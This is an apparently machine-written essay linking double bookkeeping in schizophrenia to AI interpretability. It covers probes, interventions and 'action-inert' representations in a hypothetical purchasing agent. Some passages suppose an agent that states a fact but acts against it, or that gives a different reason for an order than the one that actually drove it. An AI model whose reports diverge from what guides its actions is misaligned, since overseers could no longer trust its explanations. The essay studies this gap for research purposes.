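# Beliefs that do not guide action: double bookkeeping in delusion and walled-off representations in AI

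## What double bookkeeping is, and what it would mean for an AI

In psychiatry, double bookkeeping means holding a delusion with conviction while living everyday life according to the shared view of reality. Clinicians know it mainly from schizophrenia. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, describe a patient on an open ward who claimed that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him. He then went out to a kiosk beyond the hospital, apparently undisturbed, and bought an ice cream. Another patient accused the nurses of trying to poison him but gladly ate the food they served.

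The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who founded the concept of schizophrenia, coined the term "double bookkeeping" in a 1911 monograph. Some patients at his hospital claimed to be kings, emperors or popes, yet most of them did "quite banal work". Those who claimed to be generals did not try to command anybody. Bleuler raised the point while listing the mental functions that the illness leaves intact, because he had noticed that even deeply psychotic patients were acutely aware of what went on around them. He never defined the term, and later writers have used it in more than one way. *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)* (2025), a philosophy paper, uses it to mean only that delusions need not lead to action that fits their content. Parnas and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean living in two levels of reality at once.

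The most famous testimony comes from Daniel Paul Schreber, an appeals court judge in Saxony who spent thirteen years in asylums and published his *Memoirs of My Nervous Illness* in 1903. Schreber believed that divine forces were changing him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new human race. When he sued for release from involuntary confinement, the superintendent of his asylum told the court that Schreber took his delusions for unassailable truth and for an adequate motive for action. In a reply that Porcher quotes at length in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, Schreber answered the first claim with a decisive "yes" and the second with "the strongest possible 'no'". He said that his delusions concerned God and the beyond, and could never influence his behaviour in worldly matters. He won the suit, according to *On Memoirs of My Nervous Illness, by Daniel Paul Schreber* (2015),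 a short reflection on the book in a psychiatric journal.

Schreber had a strong motive to say this, since his liberty depended on it, and his claim covered only "worldly" matters. In the same memoir, he describes standing before a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing what looked to him like a female bosom. His delusions also led him to write the book. So his denial is better evidence that the delusions stayed out of his ordinary dealings than that they had no effect on his conduct.

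Elyn Saks, a professor who has written about her own psychosis, compares her life to two trains running on parallel tracks. One carried her academic schedule, her books and her family, the other the frightening workings of her mind, and she struggled to keep them from colliding. In a passage from her memoir quoted in Psychiatric Times, Saks recalls getting her schoolwork done while completely delusional. She also knew not to talk about destroying cities with her mind in polite conversation, though at other times she could barely contain herself. Saks had to work to keep the two apart, while the man with the ice cream shows no sign of effort.

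For *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas (2023) interviewed 25 patients, all but one with schizophrenia, and 24 of the 25 described existing in two realities. One patient described living both in the world where everybody knows that "the table is a table" and in a private world of visions and voices, and said it was easy to keep them apart. Patients' two realities sometimes collided, typically when the illness flared up. The study excluded patients who were acutely ill or agitated, or who could not tolerate a long interview, so 24 out of 25 is a poor estimate of how common the pattern is among patients in general.

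Double bookkeeping doesn't occur with every delusion, either. Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, reviewed 46 classical case descriptions of delusional disorder, an illness whose delusions tend to be plausible and well organized, and found double bookkeeping in one. Parnas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who thought their tap water was toxic. A woman with delusional disorder complained repeatedly to her doctor and the authorities, and came to believe that the doctor, the inspectors and the mayor were conspiring. A man with schizophrenia contacted nobody and stored his water in special containers in "fresh air" before drinking it or cooking with it. He acted on his delusion too, but privately. Acting on a delusion can be this undramatic, and most people with psychosis are never violent.

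### What a belief ordinarily does

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality. The person holds it firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes, and it is not an ordinary belief in the person's culture. Critics dispute nearly every part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out that a delusion of jealousy may be true, and cites the psychologist Max Coltheart's observation that the delusion "I have no bodily organs" is not about external reality. Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs at all. This report uses the term more loosely, for a conviction that resists counterevidence and that other members of the person's culture would dismiss, whether or not it counts as a belief.

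The doubt about belief arises because philosophers commonly identify a belief by what it does. Suppose a visitor to the hospital came to believe that gunmen were waiting outside. The visitor would infer that the car park was dangerous, say so if asked, be frightened, and stay indoors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) similarly says that a belief typically feeds inference, leads to sincere assertion, leads to surprise if it proves false, and combines with desires to produce intentions. On one widely held view, a belief involves a representation, meaning a state inside a person or system that carries information about something. The representation counts as a belief only if the mind uses it, or stands ready to use it, in these ways.

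Double bookkeeping cuts some of these links and leaves others intact, and which ones it cuts varies from case to case. The man with the ice cream told people about the CIA, so the link to speech held. The link to action failed, at least on that outing, and apparently the link to fear did too. There is no record of what he inferred. Schreber filled chapters with inferences from his delusions but, by his own account, kept the delusions out of his worldly conduct. Saks felt the fear but held back from speaking about her delusions, following a rule she still understood.

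The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a delusion can be diagnosed only if the patient reports it, spontaneously or under questioning. A person who never spoke of a delusion or acted on it would not appear in the clinical literature. The fact that patients so often report delusions they do not act on may therefore reflect how cases are detected, as well as the nature of delusion.

### Decoding, report and use in a language model

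No published work seems to develop the comparison between double bookkeeping and AI at length. The comparison is an inference from a structural similarity, since in both cases one can ask which of the usual links between information and behavior hold. It does not imply that AI systems are ill or that patients are like machines.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to produce probabilities for the next piece of text. These lists of numbers are the model's internal activity. A pattern in that activity is a representation if it carries information, for instance if it differs reliably between texts about open factories and texts about factories that have closed. When the model works as an agent, some of the text it produces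 consists of commands, such as to send an email or place an order.

Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained separately from the model. They run the model on a set of texts, some about open factories and some about closed ones, and record its internal activity for each. They then train the probe to tell the two kinds apart from that activity and test it on new texts. If it succeeds, the information is decodable. But the probe learned from the researchers' labels, and its success does not show whether the model's own later layers use the same pattern.

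Further training, often called fine-tuning, uses more examples to adjust the model's weights a little at each step, so that the outputs developers want become more probable. This may change a representation, or only change what later layers do with it. The model could start using information it previously ignored, so a finding about whether a model uses a representation applies only to the version tested.

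Take an agent that does a company's purchasing. Somewhere in its records is a notice that a supplier's factory has closed. There are three separate things to find out:

- Can a probe decode the closure from the model's internal activity?
- Does the model report the closure when someone asks about the supplier?
- Does the closure change what the model orders?

What the model says, what it does and what a probe detects can differ. If the model says that the factory has closed and sends it an order anyway, it resembles the man at the kiosk. It might instead switch suppliers but talk about prices when asked why, in which case the information shapes its action without appearing in its report. Or it might neither mention the closure nor act on it, so that only the probe reveals the information. Clinical psychiatry could hardly ever detect this last case, because a clinician has no probe. Even if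 a probe finds nothing, the information may be present in a form that the classifier cannot read.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the first question, whether a system contains the information, from the third, whether that information guides what the system does, and shows that neuroscientists had to make the same distinction. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object. Experiments on neural networks have found the same gap. Whether a model can report the information needs to be a separate question because a language model talks and acts through the same channel, text, so people can easily mistake a correct answer for proof that the model will act on it.

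### Action-inert representations

The agent may have used the notice even though it ordered from the closed factory. It could have found no other supplier, or bet that the factory would reopen. To find out whether a representation affects action, researchers have to change it and compare the agent's behaviour. For example, they might replace the pattern for "closed" with the pattern for "open", leave everything else the same, and see whether the orders change. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of selective removal or alteration as the most common way to link information inside a network to its behaviour.

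A representation is action-inert, then, if changing it leaves the distribution of the system's actions the same, within a stated tolerance, over a stated set of situations. Write S for the set of situations and ε for the tolerance. For every situation s in S, the condition is:

D( P(action | s), P(action | s, representation changed) ) ≤ ε

P is the probability distribution over the possible actions. The definition uses distributions because a model may act differently on two runs of the same situation. D measures the distance between two distributions, and a convenient choice is the largest difference that the change makes to the probability of any action or group of actions. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02. If the agent orders from the closed factory 40 per cent of the time before the change and 41 per cent after it, and the rest of its behaviour changes no more than that, the representation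 passes in that situation. If the agent orders from the closed factory 55 per cent of the time after the change, the representation fails. The condition applies to each situation separately because, in an average, a rise in one situation could cancel a fall in another.

"Action" also needs a definition. If answering a question counts as an action, then this representation is not inert when it causes the model to report the closure correctly. For the comparison with double bookkeeping, it makes sense to count orders, payments and messages to outsiders as actions, and answers to direct questions about the closure as reports.

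A claim that a representation is inert covers only the situations in the set S. Suppose researchers try 300 situations, drawn at random from the agent's ordinary work, and see no effect. A kind of situation that comes up once in 10,000 cases had about a 97 per cent chance of being absent from the sample, and the representation might matter a great deal there. For the patient, the set contains only one situation, a walk to a kiosk. Nobody knows whether he would have got into a stranger's car. No one could remove the delusion for an afternoon to see whether he would have behaved differently without it, so "inert" can only be an analogy when applied to patients.

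The intervention itself can also produce misleading results. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. In animals, an intervention can instead overstate a brain region's role. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover, which suggests that the sudden change also upset other circuits. In the purchasing agent, overwriting a pattern might have no effect because a second copy of the same information still guides action, in which case only the overwritten representation, and not the information, would be action-inert.

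The question matters for AI systems for two reasons. First, a model may accidentally fail to use information that would have prevented a mistake, and a developer who sees that information decoded or in the model's output may wrongly assume that it guides what the model does. Here the information is usually true and the problem is that the model does not use it, whereas the man at the kiosk was better off for not acting on what he said. Second, developers may want a system to keep a piece of information without using it for some or all of its actions. This report calls such information a walled-off belief, and any unintended effect it has on behaviour a leak. These two cases call for different amounts of evidence. A single situation in which the closure should have changed the order, and did not, is enough to expose an accidental failure, but a designer who relies on the wall needs it to hold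 in every situation the system will meet, including those nobody thought to test.

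## The view that a delusion which does not guide action is not a belief

The man who said that CIA agents were waiting to kill him, and then went out for an ice cream, behaved as if he did not believe it. Some philosophers think that he didn't. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, who defend the doxastic view (the view that delusions are beliefs), set out the opposing argument in three steps:

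1. Guiding action is part of what makes a state a belief.
2. Delusions do not guide action.
3. Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

Step 2 is false of delusions in general. People have moved cities, changed jobs and cut off their families because of a delusion. The argument is stronger when applied to one patient and one delusion at a time: this man's conviction about the agents does not guide what he does, so he does not believe in them. This version depends heavily on step 1.

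One argument that a belief has to guide action comes from an example in *Mad Belief?* (Schwitzgebel, 2011). Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Daiyu who supposedly came to believe that most pearls are white by watching a sunset. She says that most pearls are black, and would not suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. The only effects of her "belief" are that she flushes on the left side when she talks on the telephone and says "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel thinks, plausibly, that she has no such belief. A state is a belief only if it functions as one in the person who has it, however similar states function in other people.

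Daiyu's state does none of that, whereas a delusion usually at least leads to sincere assertion. So a defender of the argument also has to explain why assertion isn't enough for belief. Schwitzgebel answers that we care what people believe because beliefs shape what they do, feel and take for granted, and he borrows the philosopher Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as the maps by which we steer. Talking is one of the things beliefs guide, but a concept defined by talk alone would not deserve the central place that belief has in our understanding of the mind.

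The clinical evidence for the argument comes largely from two delusions. People with the Capgras delusion maintain that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a spouse, and people with the Cotard delusion maintain that they are dead. Frankish (2014), in *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, doubts that we could guess patients' delusions if they did not tell us. One early Cotard patient arranged their own funeral, but most do not. People with the Capgras delusion do not usually search for the missing spouse or report a break-in. Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, adds that they are often unmoved by the spouse's fate, and that most do not revise the rest of their picture of the world to fit the supposed abduction.

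The argument is strongest when a patient does not act, feel or reason as a believer would. Apathy might explain why a man does not look for his wife, and perhaps why he is not upset, but it explains less well why he draws no conclusions about where she has gone. Patients do sometimes reason from their delusions, however. Porcher cites a Cotard patient, JK, who agreed that she could feel her heart beat. When her interviewers suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she used her delusion as a premise to reject the suggestion, replying that it could not be evidence, since she was dead and still felt her heart beat.

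### What the state might be instead

In *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations*, the philosopher Gregory Currie (2000) proposes that the patient imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief. He builds on the psychologist Chris Frith's claim that schizophrenia centrally involves a loss of the sense of agency, the sense that one's thoughts and movements are one's own doing. People can normally tell that they are producing what they imagine. A patient who cannot may take the thought for something they have learned about the world. On this account, the man at the kiosk imagines, rather than believes, that agents surround the hospital. He can report it sincerely because he believes that he believes it.

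Imagining fits the rest of the pattern well. A reader can imagine a murder in a novel without phoning the police or giving up the belief that nobody has died. So if delusions are imaginings, as Currie proposes, we should expect them not to guide action. People still draw inferences within the imagined story, while the beliefs that contradict it stay in the background, available when the imagining ends. Currie's account is less definite about feeling. Currie at first said that imagining also explains the lack of strong emotional responses, but imagining a friend's serious accident can be upsetting. In a later paper with Jones, which Porcher quotes, Currie accepted that delusions generally do arouse feeling, and suggested that belief and imagination may be loose clusters on a continuum.

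The second-order belief raises problems for this account. Noordhof argues in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* that a man who believes that he believes an impostor has replaced his wife should be as worried about her as a man who simply believes it. Currie saw part of the difficulty, which is that people who think they believe something will normally assume it is true and so come to believe it. The patient would also think he held two contradictory beliefs, and the account no longer explains why he is content to leave the contradiction unresolved. It is also unclear why he would mistake this imagining for a belief but not his others. *Recreative Minds*, a review in Metapsychology of a book by Currie and Ravenscroft, also objects that patients often do not seem fully to believe their delusions. If they took an imagining for an ordinary belief, one would expect less ambivalence.

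It is also hard to explain how patients could mistake an imagining for a belief, as Currie proposes. *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination* (2019) considers a theory on which people classify their own mental states by interpreting them in light of the behaviour those states produce. On this theory, a Capgras patient whose delusion produces the behaviour of an imagining should correctly classify it as one. Currie therefore needs the mind to rely on some other cue that can go wrong while behaviour stays normal for an imagining. He proposes the sense of agency.

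Andy Egan, another philosopher, drops the claim that the patient is mistaken about an ordinary imagining. He thinks delusions are less connected to the rest of the mind than typical beliefs are, but more connected than typical imaginings. In a 2009 passage that Porcher quotes, he therefore posits a state "in between paradigmatic belief and paradigmatic imagination", which he calls bimagination. He argues that a state can have some features of belief without the others. It could arise as imaginings do and guide behaviour as beliefs do, or guide behaviour like a belief in one setting and like an imagining in another. On this account, a delusion's links to inference, feeling and action should be partly cut, but the account doesn't specify which ones or how far.

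Porcher objects that this is ad hoc. If a new combination of features is enough for a new kind of attitude, we might as well say that delusion is an attitude with the features that it has. The Capgras and Cotard delusions might then each need an attitude of their own. Such labels redescribe the patient's state without explaining what produces it. Schellenberg gives some independent support for intermediate states in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, arguing that only a continuum between imagining and belief can explain how people become immersed in what they imagine. But that doesn't let us predict what effects a bimagining will have. An ordinary belief can also be poorly connected to the rest of a person's thinking. Noordhof borrows an example from Amy Kind, of someone whose partner has just died and who hears a noise in the next room and for a moment takes it to be her.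 We would not conclude that the bereaved person doesn't believe she is dead, only that her death has not sunk in.

In *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011), a short commentary on a book by Bortolotti, Keith Frankish distinguishes two levels of mind. The lower level consists of graded, mostly unconscious dispositions, which show in what a person does without reflecting. The upper level consists of policies of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. Frankish calls such a policy an acceptance and compares it to the attitude of a lawyer who argues from the claim that a client is innocent but may privately think the client guilty.

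If a delusion is an acceptance, its links to speech, argument and conscious inference should hold, but its links to unreflective behaviour and spontaneous feeling may be missing. The patient may or may not act on it deliberately. The policy gives the patient some motive to act, but a stronger wish, such as to stay at home and not become estranged from the family, can override it. Schreber fits this account better than the man at the kiosk does. He argued for his delusions at book length but denied that they had any bearing on worldly matters, so he treated them much like a premise with a restricted use.

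However, the account only partly supports the conclusion that delusions are not beliefs. Frankish counts an acceptance as a belief if the person adopts it because it seems true and uses it without restriction. Only acceptances held for practical reasons, like the lawyer's, are not beliefs, and Frankish leaves open how many delusions are of that kind. Noordhof doubts that many are, because it is hard to see what practical reason someone would have to accept that they are dead. The obvious reason to accept it is that they think it is true.

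Schwitzgebel argues that, for many delusions, we should describe what the patient asserts, feels and does without insisting on a yes or no to whether the patient believes the delusion. His example is Juliet, who sincerely insists that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a Black person says something clever. It isn't quite right to say that she believes the races are equally intelligent, or that she doesn't. Similarly, we can give the height of a man who is borderline tall without saying whether he is tall. Such cases are different from moderate confidence. A person may confidently assert something in one setting and its opposite in another, and saying that they are 70 per cent confident would be wrong on both occasions.

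Schwitzgebel's account fits any pattern of cut links because it is a list of which links are cut. It is therefore the hardest of the four accounts to refute, but it also explains the least. Noordhof grants that "half-believes" may be a fair summary of someone's dispositions, but thinks we understand Juliet better by asking whose company she is in and what she wants from it. Bortolotti raises the practical worry that if we can't say whether patients believe their delusions, it becomes harder to say whether they act on them intentionally. Schwitzgebel replies that in many cases it should be hard to say whether they do.

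### How much the argument establishes

Even in its restricted form, the argument works only if a belief would have led this patient to act differently, and that depends on what else the patient thinks. Porcher quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who woke her husband before dawn, crying with joy, to tell him that they and their dog were all dead. She had concluded that she was in an afterlife that gave her a second chance to be compassionate, and she was sweet to telemarketers and untroubled by slow downloads. She also thought that it made sense "to play-act normalcy", so a delusion can give a person a reason to behave normally. Her delusion affected her inferences, feelings and actions, yet someone who met her that week and asked no questions might have noticed only that she was in a good mood.

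Many other patients do act on their delusions, so the argument covers only some cases. Defenders of the doxastic view reply that a patient who does not act may still genuinely hold the belief but lack a motive to act on it.

Those who hold that delusions are beliefs also point out that ordinary beliefs often fail to produce action. A smoker can believe that smoking kills and light another cigarette. Bortolotti and Miyazono cite research on everyday hypocrisy, and note that a firm belief may not lead to action if the person lacks confidence, fears a sanction or never gets the chance to act on it. If we still call these states beliefs, inaction alone cannot disqualify a delusion. Tumulty (2012) suggests instead that the irrational states that resemble delusions may not be beliefs either. This position is consistent, but Bortolotti and Miyazono observe that far fewer states would then count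 as beliefs. It also conflicts with common usage. In five studies that Porcher describes, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri found that people without specialist training regard delusions as typical beliefs, and that frequent assertion does more than consistent behaviour to persuade them that someone believes something.

Part of this dispute is about the word "belief". The philosopher Richard Dub suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by seeing if it can continue without the troublesome term. The question of whether a cucumber is a fruit fails this test, because botanists and cooks agree about cucumbers but use "fruit" differently. Much of the disagreement between Schwitzgebel and Bortolotti looks similar. Currie's proposal passes the test, because we can ask without using the word "belief" whether the patient's mind produced the thought the way it produces imaginings, and whether it stores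 the thought in a form that the systems controlling action treat as pretence. There is little direct evidence on either point in patients, but researchers can look inside a language model.

### A prediction for AI systems

None of these philosophers applies the argument to AI, so the predictions here are an inference from their accounts. One person might tell the purchasing agent that a supplier's factory has closed, while another asks it to play a manager in a story where the factory has closed. In the role-play, the agent should reason from the closure within the story but keep ordering outside it. If information can be inert in the way Currie describes, an agent that reports the closure but does not act on it holds the closure as it would hold a premise in role-play. Some pattern in the agent's internal activity should then distinguish that premise from what it treats as true.

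Researchers could train a probe on many claims, half presented as facts and half as premises of stories, and then apply it to the inert content. They would have to check that the probe had not merely learned to spot words such as "imagine" or "pretend", for instance by testing it on claims without such words. If the probe succeeded, they could change the pattern from "premise" to "fact" and see whether the orders change. If the inert content looks like the model's ordinary knowledge, and no such change affects the orders, this explanation is probably wrong for that model.

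The four accounts make different predictions. Currie's implies that the model would say it was not pretending, while the processes that produce its orders would treat the closure as pretence. Frankish's implies that the closure should affect the orders more when the model reasons in text before ordering than when it orders immediately. Egan's suggests a probe reading between those for a fact and a premise, but a poor probe would give the same reading. Schwitzgebel's predicts no distinguishing mark, because mixed behaviour can have many causes.

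If a mark stops content from guiding action, the content should begin to guide action when the mark is lost. Noordhof describes a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone that found something like this in people. Participants read statements about an offender, with true statements in black and false ones in red, and then proposed a prison sentence. For one group the false statements made the offender look worse, and for the other they made him look better. Without a second task, the groups proposed about seven and six years respectively. When participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5, the proposals were eleven and five years, and participants misremembered false statements as true. Some theorists conclude that people believe whatever they read until they make the effort to reject it. Noordhof thinks that people trust testimony by default, and that the extra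 task made it harder to keep track of which statements were false. On both readings, participants retained the false statements without the label that marked them as false.

An agent could lose a label more simply. Suppose the purchasing agent takes part in a planning exercise about a factory closure, then writes itself a note that says "factory closed" and leaves out the word "exercise". The next day it reads the note and cancels the orders. That would be a leak, since the closure was meant to affect only the exercise. Its forecasts and answers to customers would probably change too, because nothing in the note marks the closure as hypothetical.

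## The view that the belief is real but the motive to act is missing

Someone who believes it is raining may still go out without an umbrella, because they don't mind getting wet or don't own one. Defenders of the doxastic view start from cases like this. A belief leads to action only together with a motive and an opportunity, so a patient who doesn't act on a delusion may lack the motive or the opportunity rather than the belief.

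Bortolotti and Broome apply the point to double bookkeeping in *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions* (2012). They argue that people with delusions often fail to acquire or keep the motivation to act on them. They suggest that this may come from avolition (a failure to turn wishes into goal-directed action), disturbed emotions, or surroundings that do not support acting on a belief with such peculiar content.

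Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, describe how a delusional belief can fail to lead to action. A person first has to form an intention, and conflicting attitudes can prevent that. A man who wants to expose the impostor he believes is living in his house, but also wants a quiet life with her, may never settle on a goal. Even if he forms an intention, his conviction may fluctuate so much that the plan stops seeming worthwhile before he carries it out. He may also doubt that he can carry it out. People without delusions face these obstacles too, but Miyazono and Bortolotti argue that schizophrenia makes the obstacles much more powerful.

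### What could take the motive away

The proposed causes work in different ways, and they don't all fit the same patients. The oldest is flattened affect, a reduction in emotional response. In a passage that Porcher quotes, Bleuler described patients who "no longer have the urge to do anything", whether on their own initiative or at someone else's bidding. A goal that arouses no feeling may not seem worth any trouble. A woman could be certain that an impostor had replaced her husband but feel too little about it to look for the real one. Flattened affect would also explain why some patients are not upset by what they say, which an account of action alone does not explain.

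Avolition is harder to use as an explanation, because the word comes close to restating that the person does not act. A 2007 study by Heerey and Gold, which Porcher cites, suggests a more specific explanation. People with schizophrenia and healthy participants rated stimuli as equally pleasant and arousing in the moment, but the patients' behaviour was less closely tied to how rewarding the stimuli were. A patient might therefore enjoy something normally once he had it, yet not work harder for things he would enjoy more. He might likewise value his safety but do little to secure it, though this extrapolates from ordinary rewards to delusional threats.

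Depression can keep a person from acting even when he cares a great deal about the outcome. Someone who thinks his persecutors are all-powerful may see no point in locking the door. Depression is common in schizophrenia, and Porcher notes that people at high risk of psychosis tend to show distress and reduced motivation from a young age. A patient's lack of motivation may therefore have begun before the delusion.

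Chris Frith proposed a more cognitive explanation, that some patients have trouble accessing their own goals, so they can respond to what is in front of them but struggle to start an action by themselves. This could explain why the man who says that the nurses are poisoning him eats the food they serve. The plate in front of him prompts him to eat, but to refuse it he would have to keep the goal of avoiding poison in mind. The proposal explains the man who bought an ice cream less well, since he had to leave the ward to get it.

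Prudence is a different explanation, because the patient's motivation may be entirely normal. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie suggested in 2005 that some patients do not act on their delusions because they know that doing so could get them hospitalized against their will. If so, they should hold back mainly where others can see them. The man with schizophrenia who quietly treated his tap water at home fits this pattern, though there is no record of why he kept quiet.

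Opportunity matters too. Miyazono and Bortolotti point out that an isolated person has fewer chances to pursue any goal, and that the people around a patient will rarely encourage a project based on a delusion. Some delusions also leave very little that one could do. Bleuler's patients who believed they were generals had no army to command, and a person who believes they are dead can lie still but cannot otherwise behave as the dead do.

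### When a missing action still leaves a belief

Some of these causes are easier to reconcile with belief than others. Tumulty, in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (2011), replies to Bayne and Pacherie, who defend the doxastic view by treating a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, infer and feel. Tumulty distinguishes inhibited dispositions from lost ones. Someone planning a surprise party who keeps quiet about it while the guest of honour is in the room is still disposed to talk about it. In contrast, a man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago could by now have lost the disposition to say what he thinks. Fear of hospital inhibits a disposition, as the guest's presence does. Avolition that has lasted for years may instead have removed it, in which case the patient no longer has one of the dispositions that make up the belief on Bayne and Pacherie's own theory.

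In *Delusion and Doxasticism*, Noordhof holds that beliefs motivate action in a wider range of situations than imaginings and similar states do, but only when nothing interferes. A person could therefore have a belief that never had its usual effects if their circumstances always interfered. This is coherent, but it would let a defender excuse any amount of inaction. The excuse is more convincing if the patient acts once the obstacle is removed or the occasion arises.

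Noordhof reports two cases in which this seems to happen. A man with a variant of the Capgras delusion thought his wife was a former colleague he disliked. He was still willing to leave hospital and let her look after him, which is the kind of behaviour that makes people doubt the belief. But when she tried to kiss him he reacted angrily, and he later told his doctor that his wife would not have been happy about another woman kissing him. Miyazono and Bortolotti themselves use the other man to illustrate a delusion that seems not to affect behaviour, because he was gentle and affectionate with the supposed impostor. Someone who saw him only on an ordinary afternoon would have seen only this affection, but according to Noordhof he also once left the house to search for his real wife, and urged the impostor to come to the police station with him to report her missing.

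Differences between people with the same delusion also help the defence. Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, observes that both the Capgras delusion and the delusion that one's reflection is a stranger can guide one person's life and hardly affect another's. Some people with the mirror delusion give the stranger their own name, while others are intensely distressed to find someone in the house. The content of the delusion can't explain that difference, but a difference in mood, motivation or surroundings might.

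Miyazono and Bortolotti also offer an argument that would apply even if a delusion never guided action. On the theory they discuss, a state is a belief if it comes from the mechanisms that evolved to produce beliefs and feeds into the mechanisms that evolved to use them, even if these work badly. Similarly, a kidney that cannot filter blood is still a kidney, because filtering blood is what kidneys evolved to do. This theory conflicts with Schwitzgebel's requirement that a belief must function as one in the person who has it. It also makes whether a delusion is a belief partly an empirical question about which mechanisms produce and use it.

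They think the evidence about how delusions are produced is already good. For example, people with the Capgras delusion lack the stronger skin response that others show to familiar faces, so the delusion may well be an attempt to make sense of a real and strange experience. But double bookkeeping raises a doubt about how delusions are used, which evidence about their origin does not settle. Noordhof shares their conclusion but also asks why a malfunctioning mechanism should produce malfunctioning beliefs rather than some other kind of state.

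### Acting against the delusion

In *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, Rajeev Dutta agrees that delusions are beliefs but finds Bortolotti's explanation incomplete. A patient who claims to be the pope and spends the day in bed may lack motivation, but one of Bleuler's patients claimed to be the pope and helped to manure the fields. Dutta distinguishes failing to act on a delusion from acting in a way that does not fit it. Apathy might explain why the man did not try to govern the Church, but not why he worked in the fields.

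Dutta's alternative begins with why people hold delusions. We adopt some beliefs for practical or emotional reasons, without good evidence. In an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, a patient has a 25 per cent chance of surviving an illness, but a 45 per cent chance if he believes he will survive. That belief goes against the evidence but helps him. A delusion, on Dutta's account, also goes against the evidence but does the person more harm than good. Dutta imagines a young man in early psychosis who feels unsafe and cut off from other people. Believing that the FBI is following him relieves some of the tension by giving him a reason for the feeling. Because he did not adopt the belief on the basis of evidence, evidence against it has less effect.

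To explain double bookkeeping, Dutta divides beliefs between two compartments. Explicit beliefs are the ones a person endorses and would defend in argument, and implicit beliefs guide what the person does without reflection. The man at the kiosk explicitly believes that CIA agents are outside and implicitly believes that they are not. If he held the delusion in both compartments, he would stay indoors. A person might also hold a delusion only implicitly, feeling and acting as if someone were following them while sincerely denying it. Beliefs can pass from one compartment to the other, but not automatically. Someone with a phobia may accept a therapist's argument that spiders are harmless and still run from them until gradual exposure changes the implicit belief.

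This account explains the ice cream better, because it gives the man a belief on which going out makes sense. But Dutta defines the compartments by what they do and does not claim that they correspond to separate structures in the brain. Saying that the man's implicit compartment contains the ordinary belief therefore adds little to saying that he acts, unreflectively, as if nobody were waiting for him. The account also works best for unreflective action, but Schreber thought about his delusions for years and still denied that they were a motive for worldly action.

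### Can a lack of motive be selective?

A general loss of motivation should make people inactive, but many people who show double bookkeeping are busy. Saks, for example, did her academic work while completely delusional. Parnas and colleagues say that double bookkeeping is clearest in stable patients, and that people in acute psychosis may act out their psychotic experiences. This does not settle whether the motivational view is right. One might expect the most unwell patients to have the least drive, which would count against the view, but apathy can persist after an acute episode, and an acute episode may bring fear, which is a strong motive.

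Comparing schizophrenia with delusional disorder gives the view some support. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues report that patients with schizophrenia, unlike those with delusional disorder, often do not act on their delusions, and loss of drive is characteristic of schizophrenia but not of delusional disorder. But the reviewers suggest another explanation. In schizophrenia, the delusional world may be immediately real to the patient, without any need to check it against the shared one, so the patient feels less need to seek proof or act.

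The best reply to the problem of patients who are busy but do not act on their delusions is that a person can have a motive to do some things and not others. Saks's studies came with deadlines, teachers and the prospect of a degree. Her belief that she could destroy cities with her mind gave her no comparable task, and nobody would have helped her with one. Fear of hospital also discourages patients from acting on delusions but not from studying. Defenders of this view can therefore explain selective inaction by prudence, conflicting goals or lack of support, but not by avolition alone. They need evidence for the specific obstacle besides the patient's inaction, because otherwise the explanation would fit any patient.

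The reply fits Saks much better than the man at the kiosk, who could have stayed on the ward with no effort and without getting into trouble. Noordhof describes someone who believes a gun is unloaded but still refuses £5 to point it at their own head and pull the trigger, because even a small doubt matters when the stakes are that high. Applied to the man at the kiosk, the same reasoning counts against the defender. Suppose the man valued his life a million times as much as an ice cream. He should have gone out only if he thought the chance of being killed on the way was below one in a million, but he had just said that agents were waiting to kill him.

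Perhaps he did not care whether he died, or had an unstated reason to think he was safe. If neither is true, he was acting on a different estimate of the danger from the one he stated, and his motivation does not explain the walk. The motivational view is therefore much better at explaining what patients fail to do, as with the husband who does not search for his wife, than at explaining actions that would be dangerous if their delusions were true.

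### What a new payoff would do in an AI system

Applying this view to AI is again an inference. If a model's unused information is like an ordinary belief without a motive, the model stores it intact, like anything else it knows, and it goes unused only while no goal makes it useful. Given a new objective, tool or opportunity, the model should then start using the information without further training or new evidence.

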